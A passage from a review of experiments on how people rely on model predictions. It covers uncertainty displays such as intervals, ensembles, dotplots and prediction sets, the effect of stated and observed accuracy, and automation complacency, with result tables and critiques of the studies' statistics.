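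The table gives the percentage of choices in which participants adopted the model's prediction. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the adoption rates at low and high uncertainty.

| Display | First group: low | First group: high | Gap | Second group: low | Second group: high | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 59 | 58 | 1 | 56 | 38 | 18 |
| Violin plot | 65 | 53 | 12 | 69 | 44 | 25 |
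| Question marks | 74 | 52 | 22 | 70 | 30 | 40 |

The uncertain cases were unusual applicants, hard for both people and the model. People might adopt fewer of the uncertain predictions just because those predictions looked strange, and in the second group they adopted fewer even when no uncertainty was shown. The relevant measure is therefore how much a display widens the gap in adoption between certain and uncertain predictions. The question marks widened it by 21 points in the first group and 22 in the second, and the violin plot by 11 and 7. The effect of the display depended significantly on the level of uncertainty in both groups (p = 0.006 and p = 0.029).

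The uncertainty displays mainly affected whether people adopted predictions the model was sure of. When uncertainty was low, the odds of adopting the prediction were 1.56 times as high with a display as without one in the first group, and 1.85 times as high in the second. When uncertainty was high, the two displays taken together had no significant effect in either group. This supports the conjecture less than the gaps suggest, because the conjecture concerns people following uncertain predictions too closely.

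Before the main task, participants saw the model's predictions for ten applicants, with both uncertainty displays and the true outcomes, and then its average error on those ten. This gave them more reason to believe the displays than people had in the rent study. They also had to pass a quiz that tested, among other things, whether they could tell high uncertainty from low. Of the 162 people who started the quiz, 56 failed, so the results describe people who could read the displays when asked to.

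Participants directed their reliance better when they saw an uncertainty display, but their average error was not significantly different from their error with the prediction alone. One reason may be that rejecting the uncertain predictions wasn't clearly right. Zhao and colleagues treated rejection as the appropriate response, but even for the applicants with uncertain predictions, participants' errors were about 5 percentile points smaller when they saw the model's prediction than when they saw only the data. The best response may have been to move their estimates part of the way towards the prediction.

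Low uncertainty made up about 12% of the reasons participants gave for adopting a prediction, and high uncertainty made up about 13% of the reasons they gave for rejecting one. Far more often, they wrote that the prediction did or didn't seem reasonable. People seem to compare a prediction with their own idea of the answer first, and to use the uncertainty display to decide in only a minority of cases.

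### Making uncertainty harder to overlook

Leffrang and Müller (2021) found in *Should I Follow this Model?* that one way of showing uncertainty made people follow a model less. Seventy-nine first-year students forecast how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy in nine unnamed countries one, two and three weeks ahead. After each set of forecasts, they saw the model's forecasts and could revise their own. Three of the countries were warm-ups, and the other six gave 474 observations.

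For each country, the model's forecast appeared in one of three forms, chosen at random: a line with no uncertainty shown, a line with a shaded 95% interval, or an *ensemble display*, which draws many possible futures (here, twenty) as separate lines. Every participant worked with all three.

The shaded interval made no detectable difference. With the ensemble display, participants' final forecasts were about 45% further from the model's than with the plain line, and their adjustments were about 55% smaller. Both percentages come from an analysis of logarithms, which makes the figure for adjustments less reliable. Some participants did not adjust at all, and because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added 0.001 to every adjustment. On a logarithmic scale, 0.001 is extremely far from a typical adjustment of 10. If about 9 more forecasts in every 100 stayed unchanged with the ensemble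 display, that alone would produce the whole 55% difference. The distance between participants' final forecasts and the model's doesn't have this problem, and it also suggests that they followed the model less with the ensemble display.

Leffrang and Müller think that participants focused on the central line and disregarded the shaded interval, whereas twenty diverging lines made them notice how uncertain the forecast was. This fits research finding that people follow advisers less when the advisers seem unsure. But they also mention that the lines may simply have confused participants. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it varied only how the uncertainty was displayed, not how much there was. To show that awareness of uncertainty was responsible, researchers would have to find that the twenty lines lower reliance more when they spread widely than when they stay close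 together.

It is also unclear whether following the model less was sensible. The model's median error was 10.9, compared with 17.7 for the students' first forecasts, but a few very bad forecasts made its average error slightly larger than theirs (33.2 against 31.5). The students received exam credit for conscientious work and no reward for accuracy, so they had less reason than participants in the other studies to work out how much the model could help them.

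### Adding an interval to advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) collected by far the most data, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. People predicted the results of basketball, baseball or American football games, the number of COVID-19 deaths by a certain date, or other people's answers to a survey. They then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, either alone or with a confidence interval. For a football game, for example, the model might predict a total of 45 points, with a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

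In eleven of the twelve studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and in seven of those the difference was statistically significant. In the sports studies, participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's guess over their own. In the study of COVID-19 deaths, the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52. These effects are small, but they are in the same direction as the $49 result in the rent study.

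Relying more on the advice usually improved accuracy, because the advice was better on average than the participants' own predictions. Even so, in most of these studies they chose it well under half the time. The exception is a baseball study in which the supposed adviser's predictions were random numbers. Participants would have done better to keep their own predictions, but showing an interval still raised the share who took the random advice from 31% to 35%.

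Three of the baseball studies also showed some participants the adviser's predictions for 15 recent games next to the results. This raised the use of advice by 9 percentage points in one study and lowered it by 5 and 4 points in the others. The increase may have occurred because participants in that study had no other guide to how many hits to expect in a game. The effect of the interval was about the same whether or not people had seen the past results (p ≥ 0.477 for every interaction). These findings are relevant to the conjecture but don't test it, because the studies compared a known record with an unknown one and an interval with no interval. A test would need to compare an excellent record with an ordinary one and a wide interval with a narrow one.

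Another study did vary the width of the interval. Participants predicted survey answers and saw the adviser's guess alone, with a 75% interval or with a 95% interval. They chose the advice 34.8% of the time without an interval, 40.6% with the 75% interval and 40.8% with the 95% interval. This suggests that a wider interval does not put people off. But for the same prediction, a 95% interval has to be wider than a 75% interval (1.7 times as wide for a bell curve), and both describe the same uncertainty. People who understood this perfectly would respond to both in the same way, so the result can't show whether people would follow a less certain adviser just as closely. As in the rent study, each participant saw only one kind of interval.

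### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict between these studies is only apparent. In Leffrang and Müller's experiment, the estimated effect of a shaded interval on final disagreement was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from about 22% less to about 26% more. The experiment was therefore too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one Gaertig and Simmons found. Two differences still need explaining. The ensemble display lowered reliance while the curves in the rent study raised it, and people responded to the level of uncertainty in the admissions task but not detectably in the rent task.

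People who see only a single number have to guess how accurate it is. If a distribution shows less uncertainty than they had assumed, they will rely on the model more. Gaertig and Simmons also suggest that an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen may not be credible, and that an interval lets people check their own estimates. Someone who predicted 75 points, for example, may reconsider on learning that the model gives a 75% chance of a result between 30 and 60. Twenty diverging forecasts of hospital beds may have reduced students' reliance by making the future look less predictable than they had assumed from a single line.

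How an adviser expresses doubt matters too. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, in which people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" but not of those who gave ranges or numerical probabilities. A range can make an adviser look expert, and a curve over rents may have had the same effect. Rude (2023) asks whether the conflicting findings depend on what kind of uncertainty people think they are seeing. Most people accept that nobody can know the score of next week's game, so giving a range needn't reflect badly on the forecaster. They may be less forgiving when they think a better-informed adviser would know the answer.

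The difficulty of the task may also affect how people respond. Leffrang and Müller describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on predicting water-pipe failures, in which confidence intervals raised people's trust in the models when the task demanded little attention and reduced that trust when it demanded a lot. Reading twenty lines for three future dates takes more work than reading one bell curve.

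Specialists may react differently from lay people. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that experts were less confident in their decisions when the display showed the forecast's uncertainty (p = 0.011), whereas lay participants in the admissions study were more confident when shown uncertainty. In the scheduling study, adding the forecast's past performance to the display did not significantly change confidence or trust. Lower confidence could make a scheduler check the forecast more carefully or just feel worse about following it, and we can't tell which from confidence ratings.

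The difference between the admissions and rent studies probably has more to do with design. Each person in the admissions study saw both certain and uncertain predictions during the task, and had seen beforehand how the displays related to real outcomes. Researchers can detect small effects when the same people see both levels, as the roughly 200 participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) appear to have done. They rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, and this difference of about a quarter of a point was clearly significant (p < 0.001).

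Of the studies covered here, only the rent study compared distributions of different shapes. Only 77 people in it saw a skewed or two-peaked prediction, and their final estimates were about as close to the marked mean as those of people who saw a bell curve.

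## How people read uncertainty displays

The rent study doesn't show why people who saw a curve with two peaks still ended with estimates close to the marked mean. They may have looked only at the mark, misunderstood the curve, taken it as a sign of a careful model, or decided that interpreting it wasn't worth the effort. Other experiments bear on each possibility, mostly with simpler displays.

A display can leave out information that a decision needs, or people can fail to use the information it contains. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, separate these problems by calculating how well an ideal user would do with each display. In their example, someone must decide whether to salt a car park overnight. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally likely. The person loses 10 points for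 salting if the night stays above freezing, and 100 points for not salting if it freezes.

An ideal user who sees only the mean never salts, so the mean alone doesn't help them decide, and they lose 7.96 points a night on average. If they also see the spread, they salt when the standard deviation is 4 or 5 degrees and lose an average of 5.69. An interval, a shaded band and an animation are equally good in principle, because the ideal user can work out the standard deviation from any of them. If real people do better with one than another, it must be because of how they read it.

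### What people notice first

People often focus on a distribution's position and give little attention to its width. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, analysed the answers of 622 people who played a fantasy sports game. Each chart showed the points a team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how many times in 100 the team would score more with the player, and decided whether to pay for him.

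The right estimate depends on the distance between the two distributions relative to their width. In the narrow charts, a gap of about 8 points between the means meant a 95% chance that the team would score more with the new player, while a gap of about 9 points in the wide charts meant only a 72% chance. Of the 442 participants who described their method clearly enough to classify, 62% judged by distance without mentioning width, and only 8% said they took width into account when judging distance.

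Half of the charts had a vertical line at each mean. In the narrow charts, the lines added only 0.8 percentage points to the average error, and the point at which people were willing to pay was only about 2 percentage points further from the best one. But Kale and colleagues think their experiment understates the effect, because a symmetrical curve or stack of dots already has its peak at the mean, and because people were judging by position anyway. Of the 67 participants who started with the lines and relied on them, 44 still tried to find the means by eye after the lines disappeared.

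Marking the mean may matter more when a curve has two peaks. Alice's mean lies where the curve almost touches the axis, so without the mark she would have little reason to look there. Kale and colleagues tested only symmetrical distributions and warn that people may use different strategies when a distribution has several peaks.

### What people think an interval means

Someone who does look at an interval may not read it as uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli, cited in *Croissant Charts* (2026), use the term "deterministic construal error" for mistaking the interval for a range of values that will actually occur. A forecast of 5 to 12 degrees can look like the night's low and the day's high. Alice might read $17,000 to $23,000 as what a dealer would pay and what a private buyer would pay, and then nothing in the display would make her doubt either price.

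Readers who know that an interval expresses uncertainty can still misread which kind of uncertainty it shows. Bhatt and colleagues describe research in which 95% confidence intervals misled people more than 95% prediction intervals did. A confidence interval shows uncertainty about an estimated quantity, such as an average, while a prediction interval shows uncertainty about an individual outcome. A dealer with enough data might know the average price of cars like Alice's to within $200, even though individual prices differ by thousands of dollars. Someone who mistook that narrow interval for the range of likely sale prices would rely on the prediction far too much.

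People may also treat every value inside an interval as equally good. In the first of two experiments in *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025), 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a model's price range for each house and could then revise their estimates. The ranges went from plus or minus 3% to plus or minus 90%. Participants moved less towards the middle of the range when it was wide (p < 0.001), but whether their first estimate was already inside the range mattered even more. The table gives the weights of advice that the researchers' regression implies for participants told that the uncertainty came from variation in prices.

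| Stated uncertainty | First estimate outside the range | First estimate inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| ±3% | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| ±45% | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| ±90% | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The width of the range had almost no effect on people whose first estimate was inside it. Under the weighting formula, the best weight doesn't depend on where the first estimate falls. But the formula assumes that prices near the middle of the range are more likely than prices near the edges, and participants saw only the two ends. If they thought every price in the range was equally likely, they had little reason to give up an estimate that was well inside it.

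A wide range is also more likely to contain a person's first estimate, so people may mistake the model's uncertainty for confirmation of their guess. Holstein and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure confidence. If they are right, a low weight of advice can accompany misplaced trust in the model, because the user believes the model's output supports her estimate.

The rent study found no detectable effect of width. In Holstein and colleagues' study, each participant saw several widths, and the widest possible range was thirty times the narrowest, compared with about three times in the rent study. The researchers also set the middle of each range wrong by three-quarters of the stated uncertainty, so wider predictions were less accurate. Participants were right to follow them less, although the researchers did not examine whether they adjusted by the right amount.

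### What the uncertainty suggests about the model

A prediction can be uncertain because outcomes vary by chance or because the model was trained on too few similar cases. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. More training examples can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. If people are less forgiving of gaps in training data than of chance, epistemic uncertainty should lower their reliance on the model more than aleatoric uncertainty does.

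In the house-price experiment, half the participants learned that the uncertainty was aleatoric and the other half that it was epistemic. Among people whose first estimates were outside the range, reliance fell about one and a half times as fast with epistemic uncertainty as with aleatoric, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The paper's conclusion presents the difference as a finding, which goes beyond the evidence.

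In the second experiment, another 80 people priced 16 apartments. Some saw only a price range, while others also saw how much of each kind of uncertainty there was, on a scale from very low to very high. Average weights of advice were similar in the two groups (0.48 and 0.45, p = 0.32). Among people who saw the labels, the weight fell from 0.88 when both kinds were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, and neither kind had a significantly larger effect. They apparently responded more to the amount of uncertainty than to its source. The price ranges also varied, so the fall can't be attributed to the labels alone.

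In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the labels were more likely to reject the advice altogether when uncertainty was high. The evidence was borderline for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053) and somewhat stronger for aleatoric (p = 0.026).

The distinction could still be useful to someone who has information the model lacks, but the usual labels may mislead her. Alice's two peaks appear because the model has no data on whether the car was in a collision. For the model this is aleatoric uncertainty, because more listings that omit this fact would not remove it. Alice knows this fact, but if the display described the uncertainty as random variation in prices, she might not realize that she could resolve it herself.

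Showing uncertainty can also make people trust a model more. In *Trust in Prediction Models*, Ooge and Verbert (2021) interviewed four people with predictive modelling experience as they explored food price forecasts. Two said they trusted the model more when they saw uncertainty bands around its forecast, and one of them remarked that nothing in real life is as accurate as a single line. The other two thought any model should include uncertainty, and they remained suspicious because they didn't know how this one worked. Four interviews are too few to show how common either reaction is. But a designer who adds a band to make people careful about one forecast may also make them think better of the model.

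### The effort of reading a display

Reading a distribution takes effort, and people may not always think it worthwhile. In the water-pipe experiment by Zhou and colleagues, intervals reduced trust when the task already demanded a lot of attention. But Holstein and colleagues cite qualitative evidence from Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) that seeing uncertainty can lead people to reason more analytically and rely less on rules of thumb.

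In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference in response times between people who saw no prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with its uncertainty (p = 0.14). Analytical reading should take longer, but perhaps participants could take in a single probability at a glance.

People use shortcuts when a display is harder to read. Kale and colleagues showed some participants an animation of one possible score after another for each team. The best way to use it was to count how often the two teams changed order. Only 19 of the 121 people who saw the animation and described their method did this, and 40% switched methods during the task, compared with 21% of those who saw dots.

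Experiments may also give people too little reason to put effort into using the display. Wu and colleagues calculate the incentive for the car park. If a participant gets $1 for each decision and loses a cent for each penalty point, she can expect about 92.0 cents without looking at the display and 94.3 cents, or 2.5% more, if she uses it perfectly. If participants in such an experiment ignored the uncertainty, we couldn't conclude that they would also ignore it when selling a car.

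### Whether showing uncertainty improves decisions

Marusich and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's uncertainty helps people make decisions. In their first experiment, 445 people made 40 judgments each, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class, and learned after each one whether they were right. People who saw the model's predictions were much more accurate than people who saw none, and those who also saw its uncertainty were slightly more accurate still (p = 0.049). Going by the reported test statistics, adding the uncertainty helped about a quarter as much as adding the prediction. Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely when they saw the uncertainty.

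But only 2 of 150 people beat the model when they saw its prediction alone, and 7 of 148 when they also saw its uncertainty. Participants had no information that the model lacked, and nearly all of them would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. The display may therefore have helped mainly by leading people to accept more of the good predictions, as in the admissions study by Zhao and colleagues, rather than by protecting them from the model's errors.

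The paper describes the displayed uncertainty as well calibrated, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The researchers checked it with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Scores were low when the model was right and high when it was wrong. This is almost true by definition, because with two possible answers, a model chooses the wrong one only if it gives the right one a probability below 50%, which puts the score above 0.25. A test of calibration would check whether predictions with a stated probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The researchers add that their method relies on knowing the true answers and is not meant for real systems.

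In the second experiment, 600 people each saw the uncertainty as either a single probability or a range of probabilities, drawn with either a needle or dots. Neither choice significantly affected accuracy (p = 0.60 for single probability versus range, and p = 0.69 for needle versus dots).

The form of an uncertainty display can still matter for rents or car prices, because the spread and shape of the distribution can change the best numerical answer, as they do for Alice. In a single yes-or-no case, a range from 60% to 80% that averages 70% adds nothing to the decision, since a calibrated 70% is right just as often.

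### Comparing the forms

In the fantasy sports game, people made the smallest errors with *quantile dotplots*, which show a distribution as a few equally likely outcomes. With 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance, so readers can count dots instead of judging areas. The table gives the average errors for charts without marked means, when people estimated the chance that the new player would improve the team's score.

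| Display | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot | 8.6 |
| Density curve | 12.4 |
| Animated outcomes | 14.0 |
| 95% interval | 14.8 |

Bhatt and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people read probabilities more accurately from dotplots than from density curves. Intervals have a disadvantage because, as *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) points out, their width does not represent probability, whereas the number of dots and the area under a curve both do.

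People don't always decide best with the display they read most accurately. In the same game, density curves without marked means seemed to support the best decisions overall, and many people who estimated badly decided well. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) did find that dotplots improved decisions about public transport, but there is too little evidence of this kind. *In Pursuit of Error* (Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 86 user studies of uncertainty displays and found a bias towards measuring accuracy instead of the quality of decisions.

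Simpler displays are quicker to read but leave out information. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to match customers' emails with prepared replies. A simulated system ranked eight replies for each email, and participants knew that its top-ranked reply was right 80% of the time. One group saw a decimal score next to each reply, and the other saw a coloured traffic light.

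For one email, the first two replies had scores of 0.50 and 0.24. Some participants saw these scores as numbers, and others saw them as a yellow and a red light. According to the paper's discussion, the second reply was the right one. Of those who saw the numbers, 96% answered correctly, compared with 84% of those who saw the lights. For another email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both replies had a yellow light. This time, 66% of those who saw the numbers answered correctly, compared with 88% of those who saw the lights. Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light discouraged people from choosing the right answer in the first case, and that the two yellow lights led them to consider both replies in the second.

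Whether the lights help may therefore depend on where the designer puts the boundaries between colours. These comparisons are tentative, because the researchers tested nine emails separately and the smallest p-value, 0.007, would not be significant after a strict correction for nine tests. Participants rated their workload at 32 out of 100 with lights and 27 with numbers, but the difference was not significant.

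### Prediction sets

A display can also show several possible answers instead of one, and these can be chosen by *conformal prediction*. The developer takes past cases that the model did not learn from and scores how badly its prediction fitted the true answer in each. She then sets a cutoff that about the target share of those cases meet, say 90%. For a new case, the *prediction set* contains every answer that meets the cutoff. A doctor might see three possible skin conditions for a patient, and a longer list would usually mean that the model was less certain.

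Hullman and colleagues point out that the set does not show which of its members are most likely. A user might treat all three conditions as equally likely, although the model may have given one of them nearly all the probability. In an image-labelling study, some people chose an answer first and then checked whether it was in the set, much as the house-price participants seem to have done with their ranges. Others used the set to narrow the options. Doctors in another study described using sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out.

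The 90% is also easy to misread because it is an average over cases. Suppose the sets contain the right answer in 95% of easy cases, which make up four-fifths of the total, and in 70% of hard ones. Overall, they contain it 90% of the time. A user who thinks the 90% applies to the patient in front of her will trust the set too much if the case is hard. This is the same mistake as judging an uncertain prediction by the model's average record, and here the uncertainty display itself makes that mistake more likely.

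### Showing two peaks or a long tail

Many common displays can't show the shape of a distribution. The table compares what they would show for Alice's distribution, which has two peaks, and for the car's price, which has a minimum of $18,000, a mean of $20,000, and a probability that falls exponentially above the minimum.

| Display | Two peaks | Long upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score or traffic light | Hidden | Hidden |
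| Mean, plus or minus one figure | Hidden | Hidden |
| Mean with a central 95% interval | Hidden | Visible as a longer upper arm |
| Prediction set | Visible if the set may have gaps | Only its outer limit |
| Animated outcomes | Visible over many frames | Visible in occasional frames |
| Quantile dotplot | Visible | Visible as far as the last dot |
| Density curve | Visible | Visible |

For Alice's car, the central 95% interval runs from about $16,180 to $23,820. It covers the whole gap between the peaks, including prices at which the car will almost certainly not sell. A set of only the most probable prices would have two pieces, from $16,020 to $17,980 and from $22,020 to $23,980. It would also hold 95% of the probability, in about half the width, but it wouldn't show whether one peak was more likely.

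An interval represents the other car's prices better. It runs from about $18,050 to $25,380, with an upper arm almost three times as long as the lower one. A dotplot with 20 dots would also place its last dot at about $25,380, so it would not show the 1% chance that the car sells for more than $27,200. If rare outcomes matter, the designer needs to use more dots or state the risk separately.

Participants in the rent study saw density curves, the most complete displays in the table, but the mean was printed in bold. On a dotplot, Alice would see ten dots around $17,000, ten around $23,000 and none within $2,000 of the marked price. That gap might be harder to overlook than a low stretch of curve, but none of these experiments tested a dotplot with two peaks.

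## How a model's track record raises reliance

Many advisory systems show a prediction without any sign of how certain it is, so users can judge it only by what they know of the model in general. The conjecture's first statement, that a strong track record raises reliance, is about this kind of knowledge. To test it, researchers have told participants an accuracy figure, let them watch a model at work, or described where a model came from. (Rechkemmer and Yin varied the model's confidence as well, but the experiments here show the record alone.)

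### Being told a figure

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* describes three experiments in which people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. In the first, 1,994 online workers each judged 40 cases. For each case, they read about the couple, answered yes or no, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Yin and colleagues told some workers nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large test set, and saw a reminder with every prediction. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions, so differences between the groups came from what they were told about the model's accuracy.

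On the first 20 cases, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. Reliance differed little between the 90% and 95% groups, or between people who saw a low figure and people who saw none. Stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation in the agreement fraction and 6.1% in the switch fraction, which are modest shares but far too large to attribute to chance. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer had no detectable effect.

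He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) report in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that people in this experiment agreed with the model about 75% of the time when they saw no accuracy figure and 80% when they saw 90% or 95%. They regard 80% agreement with a 95% accurate model as under-reliance. If anything, comparing 80% with 95% understates the under-reliance. Someone who is less accurate than the model and can't tell which predictions are wrong should agree with it every time, which would make her right 95% of the time. Agreeing with a random 95% of predictions would make her right 90.5% of the time, and agreeing with a random 80% would make her right only 77% of the time.

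People don't choose at random, and the model was right on only 80% of the first 20 cases, whatever accuracy figure they had read. But only 68 of the 1,994 participants were at least as accurate as the model on those cases. Nearly all the others would have done better by accepting every prediction.

Evidence is somewhat mixed on whether showing a low accuracy figure raises trust in a model. In Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people judging whether reviews were fake trusted the model more when they saw any accuracy figure than when they saw none, even if the figure was 50%, which is no better than chance. The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers explained the 50% as a frequency, so people may have taken the figure as a sign that the model had been tested, without thinking about what it meant. But *Why is 'Chicago'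 deceptive?* (2020) reports that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust.

He and colleagues tested the effect of showing people a stated accuracy of 75%. Their 281 participants decided whether to approve ten loan applications, with help from a system that was right on seven. Reliance did not differ significantly between people who saw the figure and people who didn't. Figures of 60% and 70% made no difference in the speed-dating experiment either. But the loan result is weak evidence that stated accuracy has no effect, because He and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect about as large as the one on switching across the full range of speed-dating conditions, from no figure to 95%. They could have missed a smaller one.

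Another group of participants saw the 75% figure with a comparison, for example to the reliability of five-day weather forecasts. They made the right decision 48% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw the figure alone. One participant said that weather forecasts were usually wrong, which suggests that it is risky to explain a model's record by comparing it to something people already distrust.

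### Watching the model work

Halfway through the speed-dating experiment, participants saw their own score and the model's score, which was always 16 out of 20. On the remaining cases, stated accuracy explained only 0.7% of the variation in agreement and 1.4% in switching. The effect of stated accuracy was still statistically significant, although He and colleagues describe it as cancelled out.

Agreement with the model rose in every group, including those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Comparing that score with the stated accuracy should have lowered their reliance. Yin and colleagues think people instead compared the model's score with their own, which was nearly always lower. To check this, they looked at 176 participants who had scored higher than the accuracy they had read (60% or 70%) but lower than 80%. These people also switched to the model's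 answers more often afterwards. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, but it suggests that a record raises reliance partly because people see how they compare with the model.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, some saw that the model had been right on 11 of the first 20 cases and others that it had been right on all 20. Within each group, half had read that its accuracy was 60% and half that it was 90%. The table shows how likely a score at least as low or as high as each of these would be if the stated accuracy were true and the 20 cases were a random sample. It also includes the score of 16 from the first experiment.

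| Score on 20 cases | If 60% is true | If 90% is true | Effect of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | 40% | 1 in 17,000 | Not detectable |
| 16 | 5% (16 or more) | 13% (16 or fewer) | Small |
| 20 | 1 in 27,000 | 12% | Clear |

After the model scored 11, people who had read that it was 90% accurate had good reason to give up that claim, and the two groups behaved alike. After a perfect score, people who had read 60% had equally good reason to give up theirs, at least for cases like these, but they still followed the model less than people who had read 90%. So a low claimed accuracy can keep reducing reliance even after the model performs excellently. A high claim may also keep raising reliance after poor performance, but the evidence for this is less clear. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people and claims of 50% and 90%, the claim still affected reliance after a score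 of 11. Yin and colleagues suspect that the second experiment missed an effect because 60% and 90% were too close together.

In the third experiment, participants saw different scores for the model, each based on only 20 cases, and then all saw the same final 20 predictions. They switched to the model's answer more often after a good score than after a poor one, whichever claim they had read (p < 0.001). This is the clearest evidence for the conjecture's first statement, because differences in the predictions could not have caused the difference in reliance.

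### Accuracy compared with explanations

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) compared the effects of accuracy and explanations. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifier's accuracy was 97%, 76% or 3%. Some participants also saw highlighted words, either those that had decided the classification or words chosen at random. The analysis covered 286 people, or about 32 in each of nine groups.

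The table shows people's average trust, measured by questionnaire, and the share of opportunities in which they changed a label to match the classifier when the classifier was wrong.

| Accuracy | Highlighted words | Trust score | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Deciding words | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
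| 76% | Deciding words | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Deciding words | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random words | 2.0 | 7% |

Accuracy clearly affected the trust people reported on the questionnaire more than highlighting did. Without highlighting, trust was a full point lower for the worst classifier than for the best, whereas highlighting never changed it by more than 0.4. The results for behaviour were different. Without highlighting, people followed the best classifier's wrong labels no more often than those of the others, but highlighting the words that decided its labels raised that rate from 6% to 36%.

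These percentages are shaky, because a classifier with 97% accuracy gives each person about one wrong label in 15 to follow. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural measure ambiguous and highly variable. Still, they base their conclusion that accuracy matters most on self-reported trust, while the conjecture is about behaviour.

Participants also rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable than the 97% one, although it always gave the opposite answer to the 97% classifier. Anyone who noticed this could have reversed its labels and been right 97% of the time. Nobody told participants how accurate the classifier was, so they probably judged it by whether it agreed with their own labels.

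### Judging a model by agreement

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge models this way. They chose 20 speed-dating cases for which most people confidently gave the same answer, which was wrong in six cases. They created three models that each got 14 of the 20 right but agreed with the usual answer on 8, 14 or all 20. The 301 participants received no feedback.

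All three models made identical predictions on the next ten cases. People switched to the model's answer more often if it had agreed with them earlier (p = 0.006), and they followed it more even when it was wrong. They also believed it had been more accurate.

These models were equally accurate but not equally useful. The model that gave the usual answer on every case repeated all six common mistakes, so it could not help a user who made the same mistakes correct them. The model that gave the usual answer on only eight cases corrected all six mistakes but made six new ones. A user who gave the usual answers and could tell when the model was right would have got all 20 cases right with that model, but only 14 with the model that always agreed. People therefore relied most on the model whose errors overlapped most with their own.

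In a second experiment, 466 participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of them. From then on, only this score, not earlier agreement, had a significant effect on reliance. This resembles the conjecture's third statement, because knowing the record seems to have made people ignore another cue. But the models' rates of agreement with the usual answer were 50% and 80%, half as far apart as the 40% and 100% in the first experiment, so agreement would probably have had a weaker effect even if people had not seen the score.

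### Reputation

Users may know a model's record only by hearsay. Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that this would be enough to raise reliance, since better descriptions of an adviser were associated with more use of the advice. Yin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Kennedy and colleagues described pairs of models for predicting reoffending and asked people which they preferred. People cared most about the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy. They apparently treat a model's origin as evidence of its quality, though choosing a model isn't the same as following its predictions.

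People also have opinions about algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues, as summarized by Yin and colleagues, found that people trusted predictions about matters such as a song's popularity more when they believed an algorithm had made them instead of a human expert. The effect was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment. But Yeomans and colleagues found that people distrusted a system for predicting which jokes others would find funny, even though it did better than human recommenders.

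People may now expect more or less of a model with no stated record than they did in this section's experiments, which date from 2023 or earlier. The differences between groups are likely to change less than the overall levels of reliance.

### Why people stop checking a reliable system

A good record can also lead people to check an automated system too little and so miss its rare failures. Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms call this *automation complacency*.

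Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The aid was highly reliable, but it missed a few events that the instruments clearly showed. People without the aid responded to 97% of those events, but people with it responded to only 59%. Some participants also followed wrong recommendations from the aid when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

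In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain complacency in terms of attention. People with several tasks can't watch everything, and checking a system that is nearly always right seldom turns up a mistake, so they attend to the other tasks. According to the review, complacency appears when tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice.

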